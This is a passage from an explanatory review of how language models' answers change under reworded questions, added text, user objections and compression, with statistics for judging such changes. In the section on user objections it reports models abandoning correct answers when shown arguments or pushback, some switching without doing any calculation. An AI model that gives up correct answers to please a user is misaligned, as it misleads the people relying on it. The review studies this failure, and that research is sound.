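Zhang and colleagues measured instability after each training stage of OLMo-3, a family of open models whose developers release intermediate versions. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text from an enormous collection, and midtraining continues this on a more selective mixture. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on examples of good replies, and direct preference optimization trains it on pairs of better and worse replies.

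These tests used 500 MMLU questions and about 1,000 tokens of added text. They measured the probability the model assigned to the right option instead of sampling answers, which removes sampling noise.

Instability grew gradually during pretraining as the model got better at the questions. Some growth is unavoidable, because a model that gets no questions right has no right answers that can flip. In midtraining, instability rose sharply and then settled at a lower level while accuracy kept improving. Supervised fine-tuning changed accuracy only modestly but increased instability substantially, and preference optimization raised both.

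In two other families, the base model, which has only the earlier stages, differs from the finished model in the same way. The table also includes three OLMo-3 versions that started from the same pretrained model and were midtrained on different material. All figures except accuracy are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
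| Qwen3.5-9B, base | 72.5% | −1.0 | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, finished | 73.8% | −4.5 | 6.3 | 21.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B, base | 58.5% | −0.5 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B, finished | 78.5% | −0.1 | 8.4 | 40.7 |
| OLMo-3 7B, before midtraining | 25.4% | −2.1 | 5.0 | 17.7 |
| after general and question-answering text | 44.9% | −1.6 | 6.5 | 20.0 |
| after maths, code and reasoning text | 43.1% | −1.3 | 5.2 | 16.1 |
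| after the final mixture | 47.4% | −2.1 | 6.9 | 22.1 |

Gemma is the clearest example of a model becoming more accurate but less stable. Its later training added 20 points of accuracy, which should leave less room for flips, yet the loss on its worst tenth of questions grew from 24.5 to 40.7 points. Adding the text barely changed Gemma's average accuracy, but it lowered the finished Qwen3.5 model's by 4.5 points, so Qwen3.5's added instability is easier to see in ordinary scores.

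However, these figures measure changes in probability, so instability can rise without more answers flipping. Suppose that on a two-option question, the added text moves a base model's probability for the right answer from 55% to 45%. If later training makes the model more confident by doubling all its log-odds, the same text moves the probability from 60% to 40%. The answer flips once in both cases, but the measured change is twice as large after training. Later training may well have this effect, and Zhang and colleagues don't separate it from a real increase in changed answers.

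Training also changes which questions are unstable. For Gemma, the correlation between the base model's changes and the finished model's was 0.01, so knowing the base model's unstable questions would not have helped predict the finished model's. Among the OLMo-3 versions, the set of unstable questions shifted most during midtraining and supervised fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own data would therefore need to retest which answers it can rely on, even if accuracy has hardly changed.

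The training material may also affect stability. In the midtraining comparison, the version trained on general text and the version trained on maths and code ended with similar accuracy, but the general version was more unstable (6.5 against 5.2). This is weak evidence, because the comparison used only one model per mixture and 500 questions. Training that targets stability directly can have a much larger effect, as it did for the retrained medical-image model described earlier.

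## What a change from wrong to right shows

Suppose someone asks a model when the Suez Canal opened and it answers 1859, the year construction began. When the question is reworded, it gives the right year, 1869. The model may have stored the date, and the first wording failed to bring it up. Or it may have stored only that the canal dates from the mid-19th century, and its second guess happened to be right. A better way of asking could recover a stored date, but if the model was guessing, a third wording may well produce 1867.

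Faghih and colleagues favour the first explanation. They treat any-variant accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly in at least one wording, as an approximate upper limit on what it knows. They argue that a model writing a free answer is unlikely to be right by chance, since even a model that knows only that the capital of France is a city has thousands of cities to choose from. On this reading, models know much more than their accuracy suggests. GPT-4.1 correctly answered at least one paraphrase of 20.4% of the SimpleQA questions it had missed in the original wording. The figure for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K was 74.4%.

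### How the number of wordings moves the score

The next table shows how far extra wordings raise any-variant accuracy and lower all-variants accuracy, assuming a model has the same chance of being right on every wording and its answers are independent. With k wordings, a model with a 20% chance of being right on each wording is right at least once with probability 1 − 0.8ᵏ, and a model with a 90% chance is right every time with probability 0.9ᵏ.

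| Wordings | Right at least once (20% chance each) | Right every time (90% chance each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% |
| 2 | 36% | 81% |
| 5 | 67% | 59% |
| 10 | 89% | 35% |
| 20 | 99% | 12% |

Asking each question in ten wordings makes the weak model seem able to answer 89% of the questions and the strong one seem able to answer only 35% reliably, even though the models are the same and only the number of times each question is asked has changed.

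A model's answers to different wordings of the same question are far from independent. GPT-4.1 averaged 37.4% over all wordings of the SimpleQA questions. If every answer independently had that chance of being right, five wordings would be enough for an any-variant accuracy of 90%, but the measured figure was 49.2%. The model gets some questions right in nearly every wording and others in none.

The number of wordings per question affects comparisons between studies. For example, one of Faghih and colleagues' stricter filters cut the average number of paraphrases per GSM8K question from 8.4 to 4.4. With fewer paraphrases, the gap between any-variant and all-variants accuracy should be narrower, even if the removed paraphrases were good.

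Two studies with different numbers of paraphrases can be compared fairly if both report results for the same number, say five. *LUMOS* (2026) sets out a formula, taken from studies of repeated sampling, that makes this possible. If a model is right on c of n attempts, the chance that k attempts drawn at random include at least one right answer is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that is right on 2 of 10 wordings would have a 78% chance (1 − 56/252) of being right at least once in a random 5. The matching formula for all-variants accuracy is C(c, k) / C(n, k), so a model that is right on 9 of 10 wordings would be right on all of a random 5 half the time.

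### Telling knowledge from luck

On multiple-choice questions, any-variant accuracy means little unless it is compared with chance, because a model that guesses blindly among four options gets at least one of ten wordings right 94% of the time. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a blind guesser facing five options would get all ten right only about once in ten million tries, and regards ten out of ten as a reasonable requirement for calling a model knowledgeable.

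That calculation assumes that the model makes a fresh guess each time. A model that can't work out the answer but always picks the same option, perhaps because it sounds familiar, gets all ten wordings right on one question in five. Consistency therefore rules out luck that varies between wordings, but not a lucky guess that the model repeats.

Lucky guesses are less likely on open-ended questions, but they still happen. Someone who knows only that a film came out in the 1990s has a one in ten chance of guessing the year, and a 65% chance of being right at least once in ten independent guesses. The argument about the capital of France works best when the model has no partial knowledge that narrows the possible answers. It also works well for GSM8K, where a faulty calculation rarely produces the right number.

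Another check is to run the original wording as many times as there are paraphrases. If ten reruns with some randomness produce the right answer as often as ten paraphrases do, the new wordings did not help. Faghih and colleagues ran each wording only once per model, so their results can't show whether rewording helped more than rerunning would have.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested the retrieval explanation more directly. They started a model's reply with the first token of the right answer and let the model finish, much as hearing the first sound of a name can help a person recall it. They tested 16 open models on English trivia questions, counting only answers of at least two tokens so that the cue was never the whole answer. The cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors.

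But a cue also gives the model information. A model that knows nothing about the 1900 Olympics could still guess "Paris" from "P". To control for this, the researchers paired questions with the same type of answer and gave each question both the first token of its own answer and the first token of its partner's. A question whose answer is "Paris" might also get the "L" of "London". They used only questions where the right first token was not among the model's likely choices, and compared first tokens to which the model had assigned about equal probability.

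The four models in this test continued the right start more confidently on 60% to 67% of questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If a model always does this when it has stored the answer, and does it half the time otherwise, then these models had stored the answers to between a fifth and a third of the questions. Models therefore do sometimes fail to retrieve an answer they have stored, but on these hard questions they may more often lack the answer.

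Sok and colleagues also had models reason about each question 16 times. Llama-3.1 8B reached the right answer at least once on 59% of the questions it had originally answered wrong, and on 77% of those that the cue had corrected. They point out that this shows a model can reach the right answer but not that it can choose it, because picking out the successful attempt requires the answer key. Any-variant accuracy has the same limitation. When the researchers had Llama-3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and pick the best continuation without the key, its accuracy improved little because it usually chose its own wrong start.

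*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives stronger support to the retrieval explanation. It tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and concludes that the strongest models have stored over 95% of those facts. Failures were concentrated on rare facts and on questions that reverse the usual direction, such as asking which person wrote a book instead of which book a person wrote. Guessing alone would not obviously produce that pattern. According to Sok and colleagues, though, the study counts a fact as stored but unrecalled if a model gets it right once in 16 reasoned attempts, so the 95% may include some lucky guesses.

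Any-variant accuracy can also miss answers that a model knows. *Inside-Out* (2025) found cases where a model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet ranked it above every wrong candidate when the researchers supplied it. Any-variant accuracy would count these answers as unknown to the model under any realistic number of wordings.

### Asking the model to paraphrase for itself

If rewording a question helps a model retrieve an answer it has stored, the model might do better by rewording questions itself. Faghih and colleagues tested this on part of SimpleQA with a prompt that told each model to write several paraphrases of the question, use them to understand it, and then give one answer. The next table shows the percentages of right, wrong and declined answers. The last column, calculated from these, shows the share of attempted answers that were right.

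| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 51.3 → 19.4 | 19% → 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 10.6 → 8.0 | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 53.6 → 62.7 | 45% → 49% |
| Llama-3 8B | 4.0 → 5.8 | 39.2 → 54.0 | 56.7 → 40.2 | 9% → 10% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.0 → 2.0 | 3.7 → 10.8 | 95.3 → 87.2 | 21% → 16% |
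| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 → 1.1 | 2.4 → 21.8 | 97.2 → 77.1 | 17% → 5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 49.0 → 19.7 | 5% → 5% |

Right answers rose for six of the seven models, which Faghih and colleagues take as a sign that self-paraphrasing helps recover latent knowledge. But all six also declined to answer fewer questions, and most gained far more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-3.5's right answers rose by 3.1 points and its wrong answers by 28.7, so only about a tenth of its extra answers were right. If the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a ninth of the credit for a right one, the method lowered GPT-3.5's overall score.

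Writing paraphrases seems to have made most of the models more willing to guess, even though the prompt told them twice to say when they didn't know. GPT-4o instead declined more often and lost some right answers, but a larger share of its attempts were right.

GPT-4.1 provides the strongest evidence for the method, because its right answers rose by 2.4 points while its wrong answers barely increased. Even there, the cause is uncertain, because the study didn't compare the method with a prompt that simply encouraged guessing, or with one that had the model write something else of the same length before answering.

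### Voting over several wordings

A majority vote over several wordings needs no answer key. It makes the more common result still more common. If a model has a 60% chance of being right on each of five wordings, independently, the right answer wins a majority 68% of the time. If the chance is 40%, it wins only 32% of the time. (When wrong answers are scattered, the right answer can also win with less than half the votes, for example with two out of five against three different errors.)

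Faghih and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA fit this closely. The majority result across wordings was more accurate than the average over all wordings for all eight models that averaged above 43%, and less accurate for all five that averaged below 39%. GPT-4.1 rose from 73.7% to 75.1%, while Qwen3 1.7B fell from 18.3% to 16.9%. The researchers took the majority of the right-or-wrong marks, which treats all wrong answers as the same, so a vote on the answers themselves might do somewhat better.

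Voting therefore depends on whether a model's wrong answers differ from one another. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) asked models each problem eight times in the same wording and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to a problem are identical. If five answers are wrong, four of them 12 and one 15, that chance is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4), or 60%. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, it was 38% with reasoning off and 51% with it on. Reasoning raised the figure in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks.

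Reasoning thus makes errors harder to correct by voting, but also rarer. With reasoning, the share of problems that a model got right less than half the time fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled on MATH-500, where voting corrected about a quarter of the remaining errors with or without reasoning.

Voting over paraphrases has another weakness when a model performs better with one wording than with the others. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tested this with models that turn a written instruction and camera images into robot movements. Consensus over paraphrases did not raise the success rate in any setting and lowered it in two. When the wordings did not include the original training instruction, one model's success rate was 32.4 points lower with consensus than with that instruction alone. Training on paraphrases removed the drop, but consensus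 then gave no measurable improvement.

### Training a model to agree with itself

A vote needs several answers every time someone asks a question. Consistency training does this work in advance, by changing the model so that it gives one answer to all wordings. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, developed a version that needs no answer key. For each training question, it works as follows:

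1. Put the question to the model in every available template (between 4 and 15, depending on the dataset) and record the probability it gives each possible label.
2. If more than half of the templates lead to the same label, treat that label as correct. Otherwise, skip the question.
3. Train the model to give that label for every template.
4. Among the templates that led to the majority label, pick those where its lead over the next label is largest. Pull the probabilities for all other templates towards the average of this confident group.
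5. Pull the members of the confident group closer to one another as well. If all templates already agree confidently, do this and skip step 4.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-3B with eleven classification datasets. The next table shows the results for six of them before and after training. Agreement is the chance that two templates produce the same label, and F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a model misses members of a category or puts the wrong items in it.

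| Dataset | Agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (finishing a passage) | 50.9% → 77.0% | 35.4 → 70.3 |
| StoryCloze (ending a story) | 85.2% → 97.3% | 85.4 → 96.3 |
| ANLI R3 (whether a statement follows from a text) | 52.8% → 68.7% | 31.0 → 35.8 |
| CB (the same kind of task) | 46.7% → 50.3% | 31.7 → 31.8 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 74.3% → 75.2% | 42.4 → 41.7 |
| WiC (whether a word keeps its meaning) | 85.0% → 87.0% | 11.5 → 10.0 |
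| Average of all eleven | 66.9% → 78.5% | 47.5 → 56.5 |

On average, the model's answers became more consistent and its F1 score rose by 8.9 points. Most of the benefit came from the majority label, since training on that alone raised agreement by the same amount and F1 by 8.4 points. F1 also rose in 74 of 80 combinations when the researchers trained the model on one dataset and tested it on another.

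The method relies on the majority answer usually being right. On CB, WSC and WiC, where the model was weak to begin with, agreement rose slightly and F1 did not improve meaningfully. The risk is clearer on ANLI R3, where training removed some flips by making the model wrong every time. If accuracy there is close to the F1 score, both templates can be right in at most 36% of pairs after training. Since 69% of pairs agree, at least a third of all pairs must agree on a wrong answer, up from at least a fifth before training.

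Other researchers have applied majority labels to reasoning problems, in a method called test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers an unlabelled question many times, and training rewards the replies that match the most common answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this can entrench an error. If 9 of 16 replies give the same wrong answer and 7 give the right one, training rewards the nine, so the wrong answer becomes more common in the next round and is rewarded even more often. Eventually the right answer stops appearing, and further sampling can't recover it.

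*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an extreme case. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on AIME25, a set of competition maths problems that were mostly too hard for it, with its most common answer to each problem treated as correct. The share of replies that gave the most common answer rose to nearly 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

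Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **Skipping weak majorities.** *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the most common answer only when it is far ahead of the others. Otherwise weak majorities have the most influence, because the usual training method divides rewards by their spread. If 4 of 20 replies match the vote, each gets a push four times as strong as when 16 of 20 match.
- **Checking outside the model.** *Tool Verification* gives more weight to answers that pass a check with an external tool.
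- **Requiring support from two sources.** *Dual Consensus* (2026) scores each answer by the harmonic mean of its shares in two versions of a model, so an answer needs support from both. A wrong answer with 50% in one and 5% in the other scores 9%, while a right one with 30% and 25% scores 27%.
- **Using one wording to label another.** In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the majority answer to a rephrased question serves as the label for the original, and the other way round. This typically worked better than majority voting on the originals, the rephrased questions or both pooled together.
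- **Intervening in time.** *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that earlier remedies treat bad labels as a fixed defect, whereas the damage develops during training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a method that watches for right answers disappearing from the vote and steps in before the error takes hold.

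Using the model's most common answer to a rephrased input as the training label for the original is the most direct way to address equivalent inputs. An error that depends on a particular phrase in the original is unlikely to be the most common answer to the rephrased version. But if the model makes the same mistake in both wordings, the label will be wrong too. Only information from outside the model can reliably correct that, so *Position* (2026), which favours training for consistency, recommends combining such training with training on known answers.

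### When a user objects

Whether an objection creates an equivalent input is debatable. A user who replies "Are you sure?" adds no facts about the question, so the right answer stays the same and a model should change its answer only if it finds a mistake. (The user's doubt might be weak evidence of a mistake if users tend to object when a model is wrong.) An argument doesn't change the right answer either, but it may contain a reason the model overlooked, so a good one might well change a sensible reader's mind.

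In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) studied how arguments affect models' answers when there is as little social pressure as possible. They had each model write arguments for the wrong options of 2,052 MMLU questions. In a new session, the model answered the question. If it was right, they showed it one of these arguments, introduced by a neutral sentence, and it answered again. In a second condition, they also told the model that it had written the argument in an earlier session. The table gives the share of right answers that became wrong.

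| Model | Source not stated | Model told that it wrote the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

Llama-3.1-8B changed nearly all of its right answers, so we can't use its flips to identify which answers reflected solid knowledge. On average, the length of the argument made little difference, with one sentence flipping 48.4% of right answers and ten sentences flipping 50.2%. The subject mattered much more. Flip rates ranged from 20.9% in elementary mathematics, where a model can check the calculation, to 80.8% in moral disputes, where it is easier to argue plausibly for another option and changing an answer may be more reasonable.

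Every model flipped more often when it was named as the argument's author, although the argument stayed the same. This attribution is true but misleading, because it omits that the researchers had instructed the model to defend that option. A model that gives weight to its own earlier conclusions would have some reason to change its answer.

The study did not test the reverse case, in which a model starts with a wrong answer and sees an argument for the right one, so a low flip rate could mean that a model judges arguments well or that it ignores them all. The flip rates also include any changes that would occur if the model simply answered again.

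Huang and Zhang make that subtraction, using their matched control without the user's objection. They tested eleven models on moral questions with two kinds of objection: stating the opposite view, and disputing the answer without proposing another. A model's increase in answer changes under one kind was almost unrelated to its increase under the other (the average rank correlation was −0.01). GPT-5-mini changed its answer 38.1 points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, but only 4.7 points more often after a mild challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increase was larger after the challenge (21.7 points) than after the opposite view (13.1 points).

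Huang and Zhang used arithmetic questions about whether a counter ends above or below some number to distinguish real corrections from giving in to the user. Each question has only two possible answers, so a model that switches whenever a user objects corrects all its mistakes, even if it cannot do the arithmetic. Its changes from wrong to right are evidence of knowledge only if it gives up wrong answers more readily than right ones.

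Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed this test. It abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points when the user stated the opposite view and by 65 points after a mild challenge. The share of its replies with written calculations rose from 15% in the control to between 70% and 91% under four of the six civil objections, and 85% to 94% of those replies ended on the right answer. These objections seem to have prompted Sonnet to do a calculation it could have done at the start.

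Haiku 4.5 failed this test. When presented with the opposite view, it abandoned right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and it switched in 98% of the replies that showed no calculation. In one case it wrote that it was recalculating, but it showed no working and gave a new wrong value.

Written working can also make a model less likely to correct a mistake. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet's first answer with a full derivation, either correct or with an error planted in one step. Compared with the final value and verdict alone, the correct derivation made Sonnet much less likely to abandon a right answer. But under challenges that proposed no alternative, the faulty derivation also made it less likely to abandon a wrong answer. Sonnet still corrected the faulty derivation in 57% of replies to one such challenge and 38% to another, while abandoning the correct one in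 only 6% and 4%.

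## How many questions a claim about consistency needs

A company that rewords its test questions and sees accuracy move from 80% to 79% might conclude that the new wording is worse, that the two wordings are equally accurate for practical purposes, or that few of the model's answers depend on the wording. Each conclusion needs its own test. The example of 1,000 questions, where the model lost 80 right answers and gained 70, supports none of them.

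| Claim | What the data must show | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy differs between the variants | Losses and gains are too unequal to be chance | 80 and 70 could easily be chance |
| Accuracy is the same to within 2 points | The 90% interval for the net change lies between −2 and +2 points | The interval is −3.0 to +1.0 |
| Fewer than 10% of answers flip | The interval for the flip rate lies below 10% | The 95% interval is 12.9% to 17.3% |

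### Testing for a difference in accuracy

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the questions that flipped. If two variants are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a coin. The other 850 questions carry no information about which variant is better. With b losses and c gains, the statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

In the example, the statistic is 10² / 150, or 0.67. When the two accuracies are truly equal, it reaches 0.67 about 41% of the time and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. Researchers usually take 3.84 as the threshold for a detectable difference. With 150 flips, the split would have to be at least 88 to 62 to pass it.

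An exact version of the test adds up coin-toss probabilities instead of using an approximation. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found it too cautious. They recommend a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, or the ordinary formula if a slightly higher risk of false alarms is acceptable. The choice matters only in borderline cases. In one of their examples, 16 cancer patients gained a complete response to treatment and 6 lost one. The probability of a split at least this uneven by chance is 3.3% by the ordinary formula, 3.5% by mid-p and 5.3% by the exact test.

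Asking the same questions in both wordings makes the test more sensitive. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows that if there is no true difference in accuracy, the variance of the net change is the flip rate divided by the number of questions. The standard error in the example is therefore √(0.15 / 1,000), or 1.2 points. Treating the two accuracies as results from separate sets of questions would give a standard error of 1.8 points, and detecting the same difference would then require more than twice as many questions.

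Kübler and colleagues go further and recommend removing questions that are unlikely to flip, since they cost money to run and don't help detect a decline. Removing them is sound for McNemar's test but inflates the flip rate. Dropping 500 of the 850 stable questions would leave the test statistic at 0.67 but double the flip rate from 15% to 30%.

Small differences still take a lot of questions to detect. At a 15% flip rate, a study needs about 11,800 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one percentage point. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applied this standard to the gaps between neighboring models in the top ten of a public MMLU-Pro leaderboard. Even with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps were too small to detect reliably.

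### Testing for equal accuracy

Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that there isn't one, because a small enough study will almost never find a difference. Suppose a study of 100 questions finds eight losses and three gains. Accuracy fell by five points, but the statistic is 25 / 11, or 2.3, which is not significant.

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a tolerance, the largest difference that would not matter, and then runs two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a loss as large as the tolerance, and the other checks for a gain that large. Accuracy counts as equivalent only if the data rule out both. With each test at the usual 5% level, this means the 90% confidence interval for the net change must lie entirely within the tolerance. In the example, the lower end of the interval is −3.0 points, so the data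 don't establish equivalence within 2 points.

The standard planning formula is:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × flip rate / tolerance²

At a 15% flip rate and a tolerance of 2 points, n is 6.18 × 0.15 / 0.0004, or about 2,319 questions. This formula, which Singh uses, gives about a 60% chance of passing when the true difference is zero, not the 80% Singh describes. The 0.842 corresponds to a 20% risk of failure on one side, but when the true difference is zero, a sample can fail on either side. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* (Shieh, 2016) splits the risk between the two sides in this case, which replaces 0.842 with 1.282 and raises the requirement to about 3,212 questions. The next table uses the higher figure.

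| Flip rate | Tolerance of 1 point | Tolerance of 2 points | Tolerance of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,282 | 1,071 | 476 |
| 15% | 12,846 | 3,212 | 1,428 |
| 30% | 25,692 | 6,423 | 2,855 |

These numbers assume that the true difference is zero. If the new wording lowers accuracy by one point, a study with a 15% flip rate needs about 9,300 questions to distinguish that one-point loss from a two-point loss.

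*Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, which deals with drug testing, says researchers should specify and justify the tolerance in advance. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of questions needed, so researchers may be tempted to choose a looser one after seeing the data, which can change the result. The example would pass with a tolerance of 3.1 points. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI maths tutors, only 3 of 15 comparisons between test conditions passed at a tolerance of 5 points, but all 15 passed at 10.

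### Testing for few flips

Passing an equivalence test does not show that few answers flip. Suppose a larger study asks 10,000 questions in two wordings, and 750 answers go from right to wrong while 750 go from wrong to right. The net change in accuracy is zero, with a 90% interval of about ±0.6 points, so the two wordings pass at a tolerance of 2 points and even at 1 point. Yet 15% of the answers flipped, the same share as in the smaller study. Adding questions makes equal accuracy easier to establish but doesn't lower the flip rate.

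The net change in accuracy can never be larger than the flip rate, so a study that shows that fewer than 2% of answers flip also shows that the accuracies differ by less than 2 points.

To claim that few answers flip, a researcher has to set a limit and show that the flip rate is below it. This can take fewer questions than an equivalence test if the true rate is well under the limit. If the true rate is 3%, about 630 questions give an 80% chance of showing that it is below 5%. Even if no answers flip in 100 questions, the true rate could still be about 3%, since a model with that rate would have no flips in 100 questions about one time in 20.

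The effect of wording is the flip rate minus the noise floor, and the noise floor has its own sampling error. If reruns of the identical wording flip 5% of the answers in the 1,000-question example, the excess due to wording is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 7.4 to 12.6, assuming the two sets of flips are unrelated.

### A survey and an audit of compressed models

Singh tested how well published results support claims that a compressed model matches its original. The survey covers 1,707 pairings of a compressed model and a task, taken from public records of the models' answers to individual questions. The median flip rate was 12.0%, while the median absolute change in accuracy was 2.2 points. In 145 pairings, the compressed model had the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those it got different questions right. In the most extreme case, on a set of 198 geography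 questions, the compressed model missed 34 that the original got right and got right 34 that the original missed.

The factor of five depends on the number of questions, so it is not a fixed property of compression. About three quarters of the pairings are single subjects from MMLU, which have about 250 questions on average. If 12% of answers flip and there is no true difference in accuracy, chance alone produces a median net change of about 1.5 points on 250 questions, so the flip rate is about eight times the net change. On all 14,042 MMLU questions, the median net change would be about 0.2 points and the ratio about 60. Exact ties are also more common on short tests.

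The pairings come from two sources: volunteers' compressed versions of models from 2023, and newer releases from one company, Red Hat.

| | Older versions | Newer releases |
|---|---|---|
| Pairings | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median flip rate | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median net change | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Detectable difference in accuracy | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

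Compression has become much less damaging, but for most pairings in both groups, the data can't show either that accuracy changed or that it stayed within 2 points. The published counts also imply that 11 pairings passed both tests, which is possible because a real change can be too small to matter.

Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation. None included a tolerance set in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a numerical result. None came with the models' answers to individual questions on the tasks it covered, so outsiders could not run a paired test.

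Of the 16 claims in the audit, ten had enough questions for a tolerance of 2 points, judging by flip rates from similar models in the survey. Five others couldn't be assessed or fell outside Singh's method. The remaining claim came from the paper that introduced GPTQ, a popular compression method. That paper used 1,838 questions, when an estimated 2,010 were needed. Correcting the planning formula raises that estimate to about 2,780, but the ten claims that had enough questions still have well over the number they need. Singh does not call any of the claims false.

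### What carries over to equivalent inputs

The tests can compare two wordings as well as two models, because they use only the table of four outcomes. Gains and losses should cancel even more completely between interchangeable wordings, where they balance on average, than between a model and its compressed version, because compression may make the model worse.

Flip rates from other kinds of change don't carry over to changes in wording, so a study of wording has to measure its own. Even for one kind of change, the rates depend heavily on the questions. When Khan and Tiwari stored a small model's numbers at half the usual precision, 0.2% of its decisions changed on the type of question it was trained for and 2.2% changed on questions from public benchmarks. With cruder 4-bit rounding, 4.3% and 21.4% changed, respectively.

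Singh's planning figures for individual benchmarks are 2,164 questions for MMLU but only 749 for the harder GPQA, because the median flip rate was 14.0% on MMLU and 4.8% on GPQA. Singh concludes that the number of questions needed depends on the flip rate and not on difficulty. That follows from the formula, but the counts show that all the MMLU pairings come from the older versions and all the GPQA pairings from the newer releases. The gap in flip rates may therefore reflect better compression more than any difference between the benchmarks.

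A pilot study can estimate the flip rate for planning. If 30 of 200 answers flip between two wordings, the estimate is 15%, with a 95% interval of 10.7% to 20.6%. A cautious researcher would plan for the upper end, which requires about 4,400 questions for a tolerance of 2 points.

The choice of paraphrases also adds variation. Singh compared two compression methods that both use a sample of ordinary text to decide how to round a model's numbers. Singh tried five different samples, and in five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, which method was more accurate depended on the sample. A ranking of models by consistency could depend on the set of paraphrases in the same way, so it is worth checking the ranking with a second set.

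### Several variants of one question

Suppose a study asks 1,000 questions in their original wording and in ten paraphrases, then compares each paraphrase with the original. This gives 10,000 comparisons, but they are not independent. If the model makes a one-off mistake on an original question, all ten comparisons for that question may count as flips. The ten paraphrases also share the question's difficulty, so the answer to a question that is easy for the model will rarely flip in any of them.

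The design effect measures how much this matters. With m comparisons per question and a correlation of r between comparisons on the same question, it is:

1 + (m − 1) × r

If r is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, so the 10,000 comparisons provide about as much information as 2,700 independent ones. The extra paraphrases still add some information in this case, but if r is 1, ten paraphrases provide no more than one.

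The correlation is usually unknown, and a bootstrap that draws whole questions avoids having to estimate it:

1. Draw 1,000 questions at random from the 1,000 in the study, allowing repeats.
2. Bring along every variant and every repeated answer for each question drawn. If a question appears twice, treat the copies as two separate questions.
3. Calculate the flip rate, net change and any other measure from this new sample.
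4. Repeat the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for each measure is its 95% interval.

*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a study of how well models propose research ideas, gives one example of how large the correction can be. The study has 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six. Drawing whole groups instead of single comparisons made the intervals 11% to 27% wider but didn't change the ranking of the models.

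A bootstrap that resamples whole questions needs a reasonable number of them. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used only 20 questions, with 84 answers to each. One result had a p-value (the probability of an effect at least that large by chance) of 0.025 under the standard test and 0.18 under the bootstrap. The researchers kept 0.025 as their main result because the bootstrap is unreliable when there are few questions and the outcome is rare. That criticism is fair, but 1,680 answers to 20 questions are weak evidence under either method. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the standard confidence intervals also fail with fewer than a few hundred data points.

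Questions can also be related to one another, for example when they share a passage or a template. Researchers should then sample whole passages or templates. When Kotawala allowed for the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, the number of gaps too small to detect reliably rose from four to six out of nine. One of the six was a gap of 6.6 points, which seemed to need only 432 questions but needed 13,621 after the correction, because the better model's lead came mainly from certain subjects.

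If every question uses the same variants, sampling questions doesn't show how the results would change with different variants. Zhang and colleagues used the same ten added texts for every question, so their intervals describe how the results might vary with other questions, but not with other added texts.

### What a report should contain

Singh proposes a five-part standard for comparisons of similar models: state a tolerance, run the paired test at that tolerance, give the flip rate beside the net change, compare the number of questions with the number required, and release the answers to individual questions. A study of equivalent inputs should also report:

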